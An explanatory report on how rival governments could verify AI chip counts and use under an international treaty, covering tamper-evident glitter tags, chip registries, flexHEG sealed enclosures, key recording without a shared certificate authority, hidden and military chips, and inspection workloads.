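OpenTitan and Caliptra have open designs, so any government can study them for deliberate weaknesses. Showing that a finished chip matches its design is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Nobody can prove that two such chips are identical either, so a government could take apart dozens of them and still miss a backdoor in the next one.

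Inspectors can reliably image older, simpler chips. Rival states could therefore make monitoring devices with older technology, perhaps in a factory that both watch, and place them around AI chips that neither can fully inspect. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, takes the stricter position that a government should distrust any processor it did not make at home, even after inspecting it. Each side would instead build its own monitoring devices, and the two would compare outputs.

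### Inspectors' tags and site inspections

Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can split training among many small data centres, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work.

Each chip would have a unique identifier in a registry. If the registry updates over the internet, each chip most likely needs a private key. If inspectors update it only on rare visits, adhesive glitter and photographs may be enough. An inspector could glue glitter over the edge of a chip's casing, photograph the random pattern, and check the pattern against the photograph on the next visit. Reproducing the positions of hundreds of flakes would be hard even for someone who had the photograph. Both governments could keep copies of the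 photographs, and the method doesn't involve keys or the manufacturer. A matching pattern would show that inspectors had seen the object before, but not that it was a working GPU, so they should run a test computation before applying the glitter.

The other government's inspectors would check all the hardware in a data centre at the start. After that, cameras and sensors would monitor the building and its entrances, and inspectors would return for repairs, random checks and visits requested by their government. At a large site, repairs alone could require daily visits.

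The chips would still use their manufacturers' keys, but each monitoring device could have its own key, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several systems at once. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install monitoring devices outside the chips after perhaps several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

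### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each measure would take to design and put into use. They assume that a government may spend billions of dollars on evading the agreement, and that worldwide political will is comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | High | Less than 1 year |
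| Counting chips at declared data centres | High | Less than 1 year |
| Inspecting chip factories | High | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | High | Less than 2 years |
| Secure identity for each chip | High | 1 to 3 years |
| Seals or packaging that reveal tampering | High | 1 to 5 years |
| Sealed enclosure with a monitoring processor | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

"High" means they know of no major technological obstacle. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which date from November 2024. Secure identity takes longer than counting because the keys in existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government with physical access to the chips. The quickest measures need no keys, only a central regulator to keep the registry and inspectors to check it.

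Companies would document each transfer of a chip from the factory to the data centre, but the factory's own total could be false. Factories reject many chips as defective, and a government could hide working chips among the rejects. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 silicon wafers with 60 chips on each. If 80 percent of the chips work but the factory reports 70 percent, 60,000 working chips never enter the records. Inspectors would have to test a sample of the rejects and watch their destruction.

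### Sealed enclosures with their own processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, usually called flexHEG, that seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a small, open-source "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can sign statements about the chip's location or what it has computed. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its signing key. It can also permanently disable the AI chip.

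The signing key stays inside the enclosure. The chip's owner alone could control the processor's rules, or a group of governments could control them jointly, with a minimum number required to approve any change. The device might also require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Governments that controlled the updates could stop chips in another country by refusing to approve one. China, whose regulator has asked whether location features could act as backdoors, would probably want a veto over the rules and a guarantee that existing permissions continue during a dispute.

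FlexHEGs would reduce dependence on NVIDIA's certificates, but someone would still have to make the processors and enclosures and certify their keys. Petrie and colleagues propose that all parties monitor that supply chain.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) set a target of large-scale use by 2027. Building the monitoring processor into new AI chips would take too long to meet that target. They estimate 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Even if manufacturers had begun when the paper appeared in April 2025, the transition would finish between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could more easily separate the processor from the chip.

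Petrie and Aarne suggest that acceptable cost increases are roughly 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations require the devices, and 20 percent with high-level political support. They do not claim that flexHEGs would meet these limits. An agreement that only required counting chips could use a simpler version of the device. Verifying what has already happened requires an enclosure that reveals tampering, while a binding promise about future use requires one that can also disable the chip.

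### Chips with no shared certificate authority

A treaty covering both NVIDIA and Huawei chips might have no certificate authority that both governments accepted. Inspectors could instead record the chips' keys themselves. They would disconnect a server from outside networks, send each chip a nonce, note which public key verified the reply and attach a tag. They could then match any later signature from the same key to that tag, regardless of who had signed the chip's certificate.

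With this procedure, inspectors don't have to rely on the manufacturer's claim about which key is in which chip. But the manufacturer could have kept a copy of the key, so inspectors would have to check some of the tags in person. If a chip has no key, they could identify it only by its tag.

### Chips made or hidden before the agreement

As far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has centrally tracked the AI chips that already exist. Tags and enclosures can go only on chips that inspectors have found. To find the rest, governments would need intelligence work, informants and sales records.

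Electricity use helps find large hidden sites but not small ones. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so a hidden site with 5,000 would draw about 6.5 megawatts. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and the hidden site would be too small to be among them.

The treaty's members must therefore decide how many missing chips they can tolerate. Harack and colleagues describe a perfect system that covers 80 percent of a country's computing hardware, and say the agreement's purpose determines whether leaving out the other 20 percent is acceptable. More hidden chips could be acceptable under a limit on the largest training runs than under a ban on some dangerous use that needs only a few servers.

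### Military sites

An army may refuse to reveal where its chips are, because an enemy could attack them. Harack and colleagues suggest that a government could take public responsibility for a chip without giving its location. The other side could still ask for evidence about the chip, including an inspection.

They also describe data centres in shipping containers. Engineers from both sides would examine the hardware together in a shared facility and seal the container. The army could then move it anywhere. Devices inside would keep sending signed reports through the army's network, which would hide their origin. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the army would have to bring the container back for inspection.

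An enemy might still locate the container by causing an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and noting when the sensors inside registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. Nobody could open the container for repairs without a new joint inspection, so it would need spare capacity. At McNulty's failure rate of roughly 9 percent a year, a container with 144 GPUs would lose about one a month. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. Their simpler advice is to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing secrets.

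### The owner, the operator and the responsible state

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes in its worst case that a government and all its domestic companies work together. In that case, a server sale between two Chinese companies makes no difference to the United States. Scher and Thiergart would record owners in their registry, but they argue that concentrating chips in fewer places helps verification mainly because of where the chips are, not who owns or uses them. A minimal treaty record could therefore list each chip's identifier, the state responsible for it and the operator that must admit inspectors.

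Verification works less well when chips are abroad. Suppose a US leasing company owns 10,000 GPUs in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. If a treaty limits each country's computing power, it must specify whether these GPUs count towards the Malaysian, American or Chinese total. Counting GPUs by where they are located is the easiest rule to inspect, but it would let China rent as much computing power abroad as it liked. Counting them by the user's country would prevent that, but the operator would have to identify its tenants and their parent companies, as it does under the US remote-access rule.

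The legal owner matters if Malaysia has not joined the treaty. Inspectors would have no right to enter the building, but the US government could order the leasing company to account for its property.

### Technical identity or physical inspection

Physical inspection can begin soon and works for old and new chips from every manufacturer. Each government can also rely on its own inspectors instead of a foreign company's certificates. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* regards physical monitoring as necessary for the foreseeable future, because seals and hardware keys alone are unlikely to stop a highly capable state. The paper aims for a system that governments could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the cost of the monitored hardware.

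The number of chips is the main argument against relying on inspectors alone. A million GPUs fill 125,000 eight-GPU servers. If checking the tags in each server takes an hour, and an inspector works 1,800 hours a year, checking every server once would take about 70 inspectors a full year. Checking them all every month would take more than 800 inspectors and interrupt the tenants' jobs each time.

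Signed replies from the chips could provide evidence between inspection visits. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that answers a challenge every few seconds, which would leave little time to alter it unnoticed. The replies also need few resources and need not reveal the chip's exact location. However, someone with a copy of the signing key could keep sending them after the chip is gone.

Combining checks helps most when they do not depend on the same company. If a fake chip has a 30 percent chance of passing each of three independent checks, such as a tag, a signed reply and a power reading, it has a 2.7 percent chance of passing all three (0.3³). But if one manufacturer supplied the data for all three checks, a single lie from that manufacturer could defeat them all.

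The parties would have to agree beforehand on what to do when the results conflict. A chip with an intact tag and no valid signature may be broken, or its manufacturer may have revoked it to embarrass the other side. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an agreement could collapse if governments treated every technical fault as cheating, but that a government would have little reason to comply if it could blame every discrepancy on a fault. It recommends tests to learn which faults are common, followed by an agreed series of increasingly detailed investigations. If a GPU stopped responding, the operator might first have a day to restart it, then have to show it on camera, and finally let inspectors remove it and test it in front of both sides.
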